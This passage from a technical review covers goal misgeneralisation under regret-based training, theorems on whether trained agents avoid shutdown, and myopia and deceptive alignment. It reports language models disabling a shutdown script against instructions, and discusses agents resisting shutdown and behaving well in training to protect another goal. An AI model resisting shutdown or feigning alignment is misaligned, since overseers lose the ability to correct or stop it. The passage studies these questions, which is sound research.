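The same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve here than in ordinary training, because it limits the loss in every level rather than the average loss. The theorem shows what follows if training achieves it, but not that any algorithm can. If the adversary is imperfect but always comes within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the policy's loss in deployment is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$.

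Having the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, fails if some levels are impossible. If a wall blocks the cheese, every policy has a return of 0 there, so every policy has the same worst case and training doesn't favor one over another. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 in a level where no policy could have done better. In experiments with the lowest-return objective on a maze task, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's stored levels in most settings, and the agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

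The guarantee is also weaker when the policy can't observe everything relevant about the level. Suppose the agent in the five cells can't see the cheese but remembers where it has been. It can search one end and then the other, which returns 0.9 if it starts at the end with the cheese and 0.59 if it doesn't. The minimax policy chooses the first end at random, with equal probability, and its regret is about 0.155 wherever the cheese is. If the cheese is always in cell 5 in deployment, a policy that heads right would have zero regret.

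For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem whose bound has an extra term, the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret in deployment. In this example, the term is 0.155. A few levels with high unavoidable regret can therefore leave little training pressure to improve the policy on other levels.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret doesn't distinguish a missed benefit from actual harm, because it measures the distance from the best possible outcome. They propose comparing a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. Suppose an agent can do nothing, which always has a value of 0, or intervene, which gains 1 in one level and loses 0.6 in another. The agent can't tell which level it is in. The minimax regret policy intervenes 62.5% of the time. Its regret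 is 0.375 in both levels, but this is a missed benefit in the first level and actual harm in the second.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, with a mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then measured performance on distinguishing levels.

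Domain randomisation, the standard method, trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels this method needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Common training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese placed at random | 10% |
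| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in common levels. In distinguishing levels, they did poorly on the true goal but well on the proxy goal, so they had misgeneralised rather than become incompetent.

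The researchers compared domain randomisation with two methods that approximate minimax regret training. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn a common level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

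Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its latest average return there. For comparison, the researchers also used an ideal estimate based on the exact best return, which they calculated by searching the maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of PLR and ACCEL generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was the most robust, and performed well in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. Each method tended to fail when distinguishing levels were too rare for it to find and store enough of them. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed that policies occasionally did poorly at particular positions.

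In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomisation, probably because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests. For instance, if the agent could open three chests but had never opened more than one, and still opened one, its estimated regret would be zero. ACCEL then concentrated training on the wrong levels. Editing levels seems to have made the problem worse, since PLR, which doesn't edit levels, was less affected by the same bias.

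Longer training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, policies trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, they were still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than policies trained with most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

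### Two assumptions behind the guarantee

Minimax regret training only helps if it can include distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. An adversary that can only change walls can't create these levels. The theorem doesn't cover levels outside the family. Moving the cheese may be easy in a simulator, but developers may not think of every feature that could vary in deployment.

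The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary chooses. Suppose that whenever the cheese is in cell 5 of the five-cell task, a faulty sensor rewards the agent for reaching cell 1 instead of the cheese. Under the recorded reward, "go to the cheese" has a regret of 0.9 in that level and "always go left" has none. Minimax training would therefore teach the agent to go left, even if the fault affects only 1% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the two goals, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

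Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a setting where this assumption is especially hard to meet: getting an AI system to report what it believes even when people can't check the answer. In one of their examples, developers train a system to predict whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Suppose every label in training is right. A system that gives the correct label then earns the same reward as one that gives the label the engineer would give, but the two give different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

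Friedl and colleagues first prove that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict badly elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent optimal in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. (Some alignment theorists call the set of goals that fit training in this way the training-compatible goal set.) So such a training method may produce a system that predicts the engineer's labels, even if the engineer made no mistakes in training.

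Adding the subtle bugs to the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the engineer would label them wrongly. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgements. An adversary looking for high regret would make matters worse by choosing code on which honest answers disagree with the engineer's labels, since an honest system loses the most reward there.

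### Which goal is training likely to produce?

The theorems don't determine which of several near-optimal policies training will find. That depends on the algorithm's implicit bias and the network. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, for example, the input recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded each position once, all the methods became fairly robust, even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise. The copies add no information and don't change which policies are near-optimal, so the theorems don't predict this effect.

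Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxy goals that are simpler than the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, develop a mathematical theory of the preference for simplicity. They study an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to parameter settings and updates them using experience. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the group of similar settings with the lowest value of approximately

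$$n\,G + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $G$ is the regret of the best policy in the group and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The coefficient is low if many nearby parameter settings do almost as well. Because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, the learner should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

Suppose that in the five cells, the coefficient of "go to the cheese" is 1 higher than that of "always go left". If the cheese is in cell 5 in 1% of levels, "always go left" has regret 0.009, and the learner switches to "go to the cheese" after about 730 episodes. If the cheese is there in only 0.01% of levels, the learner switches after about 131,000 episodes.

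Elliott and colleagues observed similar stages in a grid world where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition, while the estimated complexity rose. The agent went through a stage that resembled pursuit of the proxy goal, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes. The theory describes the idealised learner, and this experiment tests in only one simple environment how well it carries over to ordinary training.

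Simplicity also depends on what a particular network learns easily. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), however, found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

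Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them further with another object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs. Although training had never involved such choices, the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

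The agents' earlier training also influenced these choices. Features of the first object stayed attractive after the second stage, even if the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature less.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young assume that an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, and more noticeable features get more of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 1, and shape gets four-fifths of the increase and colour one-fifth. After training on a red cross, the cross shape is worth 0.8 and red is worth 0.2. A black cross is already worth 0.8, so a second stage of training on black crosses adds only 0.2, of which black gets 0.04. The agent would then prefer a red ring, worth 0.2, to a black ring, worth 0.04,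 even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching a black object.

Brown and Young's full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and a single run for each training sequence, so the relative importance of shape and colour may not carry over to other systems.

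## Would most goals that fit the training data lead an agent to avoid shutdown?

When many goals fit the training data, a theorist can try to predict a policy's behaviour by working out what most of those goals would lead it to do, without knowing which it has learned. Much of this work concerns shutdown. A system that is switched off can't pursue anything, so staying on looks useful for almost any goal. Nick Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as survival and resources, serve so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Three papers prove versions of this claim for MDPs, starting with optimal policies and moving gradually towards trained ones.

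### Power as average optimal value

Suppose an agent stands in a doorway. It can press a switch that shuts it down permanently, or walk into room A, B or C. Once inside, it can stay or move to another room at each step, but it can't return to the doorway. We know these rules, but not which reward function describes the agent's goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

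$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The definition subtracts the reward of $s$ because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as the discount factor approaches 1.

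If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent collects that state's reward forever and the reward averages 1/2. Each room has a power of 3/4, because the agent can move to the best of the three rooms and stay there, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4.

These values depend on how likely each reward function is. If the only possible reward function gives reward only for shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a result that holds for any starting distribution over reward functions.

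### What "most reward functions" means

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the three rooms. Turner and colleagues call such a set of arrangements an orbit. The optimal policy goes to the state with the reward of 4 and stays there. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. Any four different rewards give the same proportions.

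The general proof pairs reward functions instead of listing them. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A makes entering room A optimal. Different starting functions lead to different swapped functions, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. In the paper's main theorems, "most" means only that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

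One version of the theorem holds at every discount factor, but requires the options after one action to contain an exact relabelled copy of the options after the other. Another version, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, requires much less symmetry because only the states where the agent could end up matter. In Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

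The same counting applies to outcomes other than shutdown. In the doorway example, 18 of the 24 arrangements also make it optimal to end up somewhere other than room A. Shutdown differs from room A because it is irreversible, whereas an agent can pass through room A on its way to a better room.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every rearrangement equally when they say "most", although some are more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that real learned policies are rarely optimal.

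Optimal policies do not always seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the action leading to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action leading to a state with power 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures how well an agent can do on average across goals, while the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is best. If going through the more powerful state is a detour, the direct route may be best for most goals.

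### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes parameters $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces behaviour. Let $f(\text{on} \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the resulting agent stays on, and $f(\text{off} \mid \theta)$ the probability that it shuts down. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever shutdown is more likely than staying on, some rearrangement of the parameters reverses this.

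If $n$ rearrangements always do this, and they never produce the same parameters twice, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour staying on as settings that favour shutdown. In the doorway example, swapping the shutdown reward with that of room A, B or C gives three ways to retarget an optimal agent, hence the ratio of 18 to 6.

Many decision procedures are retargetable. One is an agent that picks one of the four states at random, which ignores its reward function but stays on three times out of four under every setting. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that a simple learner can be retargeted from any one action to the other four if it tries five actions, estimates their rewards and then chooses the one with the highest estimate. A procedure that always shuts down, whatever its reward function, isn't retargetable.

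Retargetability depends on what an algorithm can learn. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early deep learning method, explores too little to leave the first room. Changing the rewards outside that room can't make it leave, because it never encounters them. Go-Explore, which explores the game far more thoroughly, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method is one that developers can apply to many different tasks.

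However, the theorem concerns only which outcome is more likely, not how much more likely it is. In an earlier example, a softmax policy chose the slightly better of two actions only 51% of the time after 1,000 updates. Swapping the two rewards would make the other action more likely, so this training process is retargetable, even though its policies choose almost at random. Training may not be retargetable at all if it is short and the policy begins with a strong preference. For example, if a language model complies with shutdown almost every time before reinforcement learning begins, it may still comply after a few updates under every reward function.

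The theorem also counts all rearrangements of the reward function, including ones that no developer would use. Predictions about trained agents need to be based only on goals that are consistent with how the agents behaved in training.

### Counting only the goals that fit training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the training states are optimal. For CoinRun, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

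They then place the agent in a state that it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. The doorway can serve as that state. There is one change from the earlier model: the agent now receives the shutdown state's reward once, whereas it can collect a room's reward again and again. Rooms A, B and C are recurrent states, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. The discounted number of visits to a room is

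$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} \Pr(s_t = \text{room}).$$

An agent that enters a room on the first step and stays there has $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if the discount factor is 0.9. If all rewards are at least 0, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is optimal. The shutdown reward must then be at least 10 times the reward of any room, so it is the largest of the four.
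2. Swap the shutdown reward with room A's. Staying in room A now brings the largest reward 10 times over, while shutdown brings a smaller reward once. Staying on is therefore optimal.
3. The swap changes rewards only in states that training never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one did.
4. The same works for rooms B and C. The three new goals differ, because each puts the largest reward in a different room. Looking for that room also reveals which swap was made, so no two shutdown goals can produce the same new goal.

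There are therefore at least three compatible goals that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, the share that favours staying on is at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 3/4 for three rooms.

The bound is exact for some goals and very loose for others. With rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is optimal in the 6 of 24 arrangements where it gets the reward of 100, because the best room is then worth 30. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is never optimal, because even when it gets the reward of 4, the best room is worth 30.

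The discount factor determines which rooms meet the proof's requirement that $N$ be greater than 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, any room the agent can reach within 22 steps and stay in meets it. At 0.5, only rooms one step away do.

### Which assumptions carry the weight?

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
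- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The result depends most on the assumption that training doesn't restrict the rewards of unseen states, including the doorway, the rooms and the shutdown state. The last assumption on the list ensures that the choice at the doorway involves only such states. Training therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and the answer would be 3/4 whether the agent had learned to collect coins or to fold laundry.

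This argument works only if shutdown never occurred in training. If developers interrupted some episodes, for example, the training data may restrict the reward a goal can assign to shutdown. Swapping that reward with a room's reward could then produce a goal that no longer fits the data.

The prediction may become stronger if the agent can return to familiar states. Suppose a fourth door leads back to a level with a coin, and the agent's goal values the coin more than any unseen state. The agent will avoid shutdown to get the coin. But this prediction relies on knowing something about the goal, so it doesn't require counting possible goals.

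Step 3 of the proof also needs an unlisted assumption that the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states during training by acting differently. Suppose that in the five-cell task, the agent always went left from cell 3 and never saw cell 5. A goal that puts a huge reward in cell 5 doesn't fit this behaviour, because going right would have been optimal under that goal. Training can therefore restrict the rewards of states that the agent never visited, as long as it could have visited them.

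The assumption that all goals are equally likely matters just as much. If training were nine times as likely to produce each shutdown goal as each of the others, shutdown odds of 1:3 would become 9:3, and the agent would shut down with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4. The previous section gave several reasons to expect unequal probabilities, including a bias toward simple goals and toward features the network detects easily.

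Banning negative rewards can reverse the conclusion. The table gives the share of goals that make shutdown optimal at the doorway when the discount factor is 0.9 and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the range shown.

| Range of rewards | When the agent receives the shutdown reward | Share of goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Every step | 25% |
| 0 to 1 | Once | 0.025% |
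| −1 to 1 | Once | 12.6% |
| −1 to 0 | Once | 86% |

The top row is Turner and colleagues' model, and the second is Krakovna and Kramar's. When every reward is negative, each step the agent stays on lowers its total reward, so for most goals the best policy is to take one negative reward and stop. Each row has the same number of rooms. The differences come from whether running for longer raises or lowers the total.

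### What if goals generalise through shared features?

In the theorems, a goal can assign each state a number unrelated to those of other states. But trained agents seem to apply what they learn about one situation to others that share its features. In Brown and Young's mazes, for instance, training an agent on a red cross also made other crosses and other red objects attractive to it.

Suppose the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features:

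$$R(s) = w_1 \phi_1(s) + w_2 \phi_2(s) + \cdots$$

Each $\phi_i(s)$ records whether state $s$ has a certain feature, and training shapes the weights $w_i$. Suppose an agent has learned to value finished work, and no other feature has a nonzero weight. If shutting down leaves the work finished and entering any of the rooms undoes it, the agent will shut down. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any of the three rooms would require a goal that values unfinished work over finished work. This contradicts what the agent learned, so the three swapped goals are not in the compatible set. If the rooms instead contain unfinished work that the agent could complete, it will stay on. In both cases, the prediction depends on what the agent learned to value, regardless of the number of rooms.

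Training doesn't constrain the weights of features that never vary during training, and being switched off could be one such feature. If the doorway's four options (three rooms and shutdown) differ only in that feature, the agent shuts down if the feature's weight is positive and stays on if it is negative. If both signs are equally likely, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 1/2, however many rooms there are. The theorems give $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ rooms because each room adds another independent chance of a high reward, but rooms that share the same features all have the same reward.

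Counting over features can still be useful. Turner and Tadepalli do this for a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the reward depends on the items the agent holds at the end. They argue that if an agent stays in the first room with a key, it must value the key more than a sword further on. Swapping the two weights would make it leave to get the sword. But this count covers four kinds of item instead of a vast number of game screens, so it can support only far smaller ratios.

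### Do random goals favour survival?

Philosophers have examined whether behavior that is useful for most goals is therefore likely to happen. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount.

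Gallow proves that in any single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer option X to option Y as the reverse. If Sia must choose whether to shut down, the odds are therefore even. With more than two options, the probabilities needn't be equal, but if every option leads to different possible worlds, each of $n$ options has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$. If shutdown is one of four such options, its probability is at least 12.5%.

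That is 500 times the 0.025% in the table above. The figures differ because Gallow attaches value to whole histories of the world, so a history in which the agent runs for longer isn't automatically worth more. In the MDP models, rewards are attached to states and add up over time.

Gallow does find that random desires favour options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or allow more choices later. The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result. But Gallow argues that having more choices isn't the same as surviving or gaining power, and that the survival of a new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance than its destruction.

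Similar outcomes probably have similar value to an agent, which contradicts the assumption that values are independent. Gallow replied to this objection in an online discussion of a draft, saying that the distribution was the most natural one available and that anyone who considers power-seeking likely should say which distribution they have in mind. That request is fair, and it applies equally to the theorems. Krakovna and Kramar do specify a distribution, but they also assume that the values of the states that matter are unrelated.

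### Does the count predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems don't support the claim that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is the conclusion people usually want from them. A person may find money useful for many goals and still not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could prefer staying on to shutting down without being willing to cause a catastrophe to stay on. In the doorway example, "avoiding shutdown" just means walking into a room. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

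Thorstad also objects to how the theorems account for designers. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a good moral value function would favour one of the three harmful acts, but that is no reason to expect harm from an agent with even moderate moral motivation. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by requiring an agent's goals to fit behaviour that developers rewarded, but they still allow every rearrangement in states not seen in training.

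The count also depends heavily on how the task is described. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, the highest of 13 different rewards falls in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could make agents stop voluntarily by adding harmless states to Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If agents would treat a large network of states much like a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much about whether they will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is modelled as one state.

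*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines what rearrangements of an agent's values have to do with that particular agent. An agent whose values favour shutdown will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. The number of rearrangements that favour staying on matters only as a claim about which agents training might easily have produced instead. This is why the distribution of learned goals is important. The theorem is informative if training could equally well have produced any rearrangement, but much less so if training strongly favours some of them.

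### What survives the objections?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without using MDPs. In Tarsney's model, an agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its utilities are random. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, and any assignment of utilities is possible except one that makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

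Tarsney compares situations by the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about in them:

| Relation between two situations | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| The first offers everything the second does, and more | More likely than not to choose the first |
| The first extends the second's options in every direction | Almost certain to choose the first |
| The first offers a relabelled copy of the second's options, and more | At least as likely to choose the first, but not always more likely |

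The bottom row is closest to the symmetry argument of Turner and colleagues, and it gives the weakest conclusion. Tarsney's argument about survival relies on the top two rows. If an agent survived and did nothing, the outcomes would be roughly the same as if it had been destroyed, because an agent that no longer exists can't affect anything. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction does and usually more.

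Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even these elementary results predict something, because an agent may give something up or take a risk to keep its options open. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it shuts down and 0.75 if it stays on, but resisting shutdown carries some risk of an outcome with utility 0. It will resist as long as that risk is below one third.

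The argument requires that the agent care only about outcomes that it could bring about whether or not it shuts down. If it also cares about whether it obeyed an instruction, then shutting down when asked and standing idle are different outcomes, and the agent can no longer get everything by surviving that it could get by shutting down. Gallow's framework includes such desires, which is largely why he finds no general bias towards survival. A model of a system that developers trained to follow instructions would be seriously incomplete without them.

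Tarsney also sees limits on how well power predicts an agent's choices. Most real options open some possibilities and close others, so we can't rank them by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

Turner has expressed reservations too. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They cite a 2022 essay in which Turner argues that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming what the network aims for. If that is right, a theorem about most reward functions doesn't automatically apply to most trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar cite the same essay and respond by explicitly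 assuming that the agent learns a goal.

### Shutdown tests in language models

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether 13 language models would avoid shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could let this happen, or disable the shutdown script and finish the task.

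Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. With one combination of model and prompt, this happened in up to 97% of trials. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the strength and wording of the instruction. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

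There are at least three possible explanations for why the models resisted shutdown. They might value their own survival. They might treat shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, perhaps because reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting past obstacles. Or they might have been unsure which of two conflicting instructions took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined the last possibility in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when the instructions clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority over completing the task. This is evidence against a strong drive for survival in those models, since clearer instructions should not make such a drive disappear.

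These experiments show that shutdown avoidance can occur, but they are weak evidence for or against the theorems. The models had a known task that they could finish only by staying on, which explains why they might resist without any need to count possible goals. They had also learned much about instructions, computers and shutdown in training, whereas Krakovna and Kramar assume that training does not constrain the relevant rewards. The strong effect of wording suggests that the models' behaviour depended on how that earlier learning carried over.

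A direct test would train many agents that behave alike in training but may have learned different goals, then offer them all a shutdown option they had never seen. The theorem predicts that at least $n/(n+1)$ of them would decline it, and that this minimum would rise as the researchers added places where the agent could stay. However, an agent that values features that places have in common might treat ten similar rooms the same as one.

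## Does the learning algorithm change which policy is selected?

Some of the earlier results depended on the algorithm. For example, ordinary and natural policy gradients produced different behaviour in the rarely visited cells of the five-cell task. Algorithms can also rank the same two policies differently, because they add up rewards over different periods or credit them to different choices.

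### A button that pays now and costs later

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe a simple case in *Open Problems with Myopia*. In each episode, an agent chooses whether to press a button. Pressing it adds 1 to that episode's reward and subtracts 10 from the next episode's.

Most reinforcement learning assumes that episodes don't affect one another. If that is true, a policy can't increase its reward in one episode by giving up reward in another, so training has no such trades to reinforce. *IID vs Myopia*, an essay on this assumption, distinguishes independence between episodes, which is a property of the environment, from myopia, which is a property of a policy or a learning algorithm. The difference shows up in the button example because its episodes are linked.

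Suppose the policy presses with probability $p$, set by a single softmax parameter $\theta$. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the agent presses in episode $t$ and 0 if it refrains. The reward is then $r_t = a_t - 10\,a_{t-1}$. A policy gradient method that treats each episode separately makes an average update proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_t\, \frac{d \ln \pi(a_t)}{d\theta}\right] = p(1-p) - 10\,\mathbb{E}\left[a_{t-1}\, \frac{d \ln \pi(a_t)}{d\theta}\right] = p(1-p).$$

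The penalty has no effect on the average update because the present action can't change the previous one. It makes individual updates noisier, but on average they still make pressing more likely.

Now suppose that developers give each candidate policy a fresh run of ten episodes and keep the one with the highest total. Always pressing earns 10 and incurs nine penalties, since the tenth falls after the run ends, for a total of −80. Never pressing earns 0. In general, the expected total is $-80p$, so this kind of selection favours refraining. (A policy that could count episodes would do slightly better by pressing only in the tenth.)

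Which policy is selected depends on how long each candidate's run lasts. If every candidate got a single fresh episode, pressing would beat refraining by 1 to 0. Selection favours refraining only if a policy's score includes the later losses caused by its own actions.

### Why a myopic agent might refrain anyway

Xu and Hubinger use the button as a simplified model of deceptive alignment, in which a policy behaves well in training to protect a different goal. They want agents that reliably press the button, and ask whether caring only about reward in the current episode is enough to ensure this. Such an agent gains 1 by pressing, whatever happened in the previous episode, but it might still not press, for either of two reasons.

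The present agent's choice is correlated with its predecessor's, because the previous episode's agent was probably similar and reasoned similarly. If both press, the present agent gets −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's may therefore refrain. If the two choices match with probability $q$, the expected reward is $1 - 10q$ for pressing and $-10(1-q)$ for refraining, so refraining looks better to such an agent when $q$ is above 0.55.

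The other reason is uncertainty about time. In a variant of the example, pressing after the thousandth step carries a penalty of 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has passed the thousandth, because the expected penalty is then greater than 1.

A comment on the essay argues that policy gradient training discourages cooperation based on correlated choices. The calculation above supports this. As long as the agent sometimes presses, the updates reinforce pressing, whatever reasoning led the agent to refrain at other times. But the updates can't reinforce pressing if the agent never presses in training, and they stop once training ends.

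Myopia doesn't determine the agent's goal either. As Xu and Hubinger note, an agent could care only about the present episode and have the goal of not pressing the button.

### Incentives that some algorithms reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on problems like the button. They were interested in systems that can improve their performance by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks more accurately by making its users more predictable. They distinguish three things that people might mean by saying that a learner has an incentive to do this:

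- The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave this way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves this way.

If performance means total reward over many episodes, there is an incentive not to press the button. This incentive is hidden under the policy gradient method above and revealed under selection over ten-episode runs.

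Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In both, the learner should optimise only the present step, and it fails if it sacrifices present performance for later gains.

In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error.

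The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. It has these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

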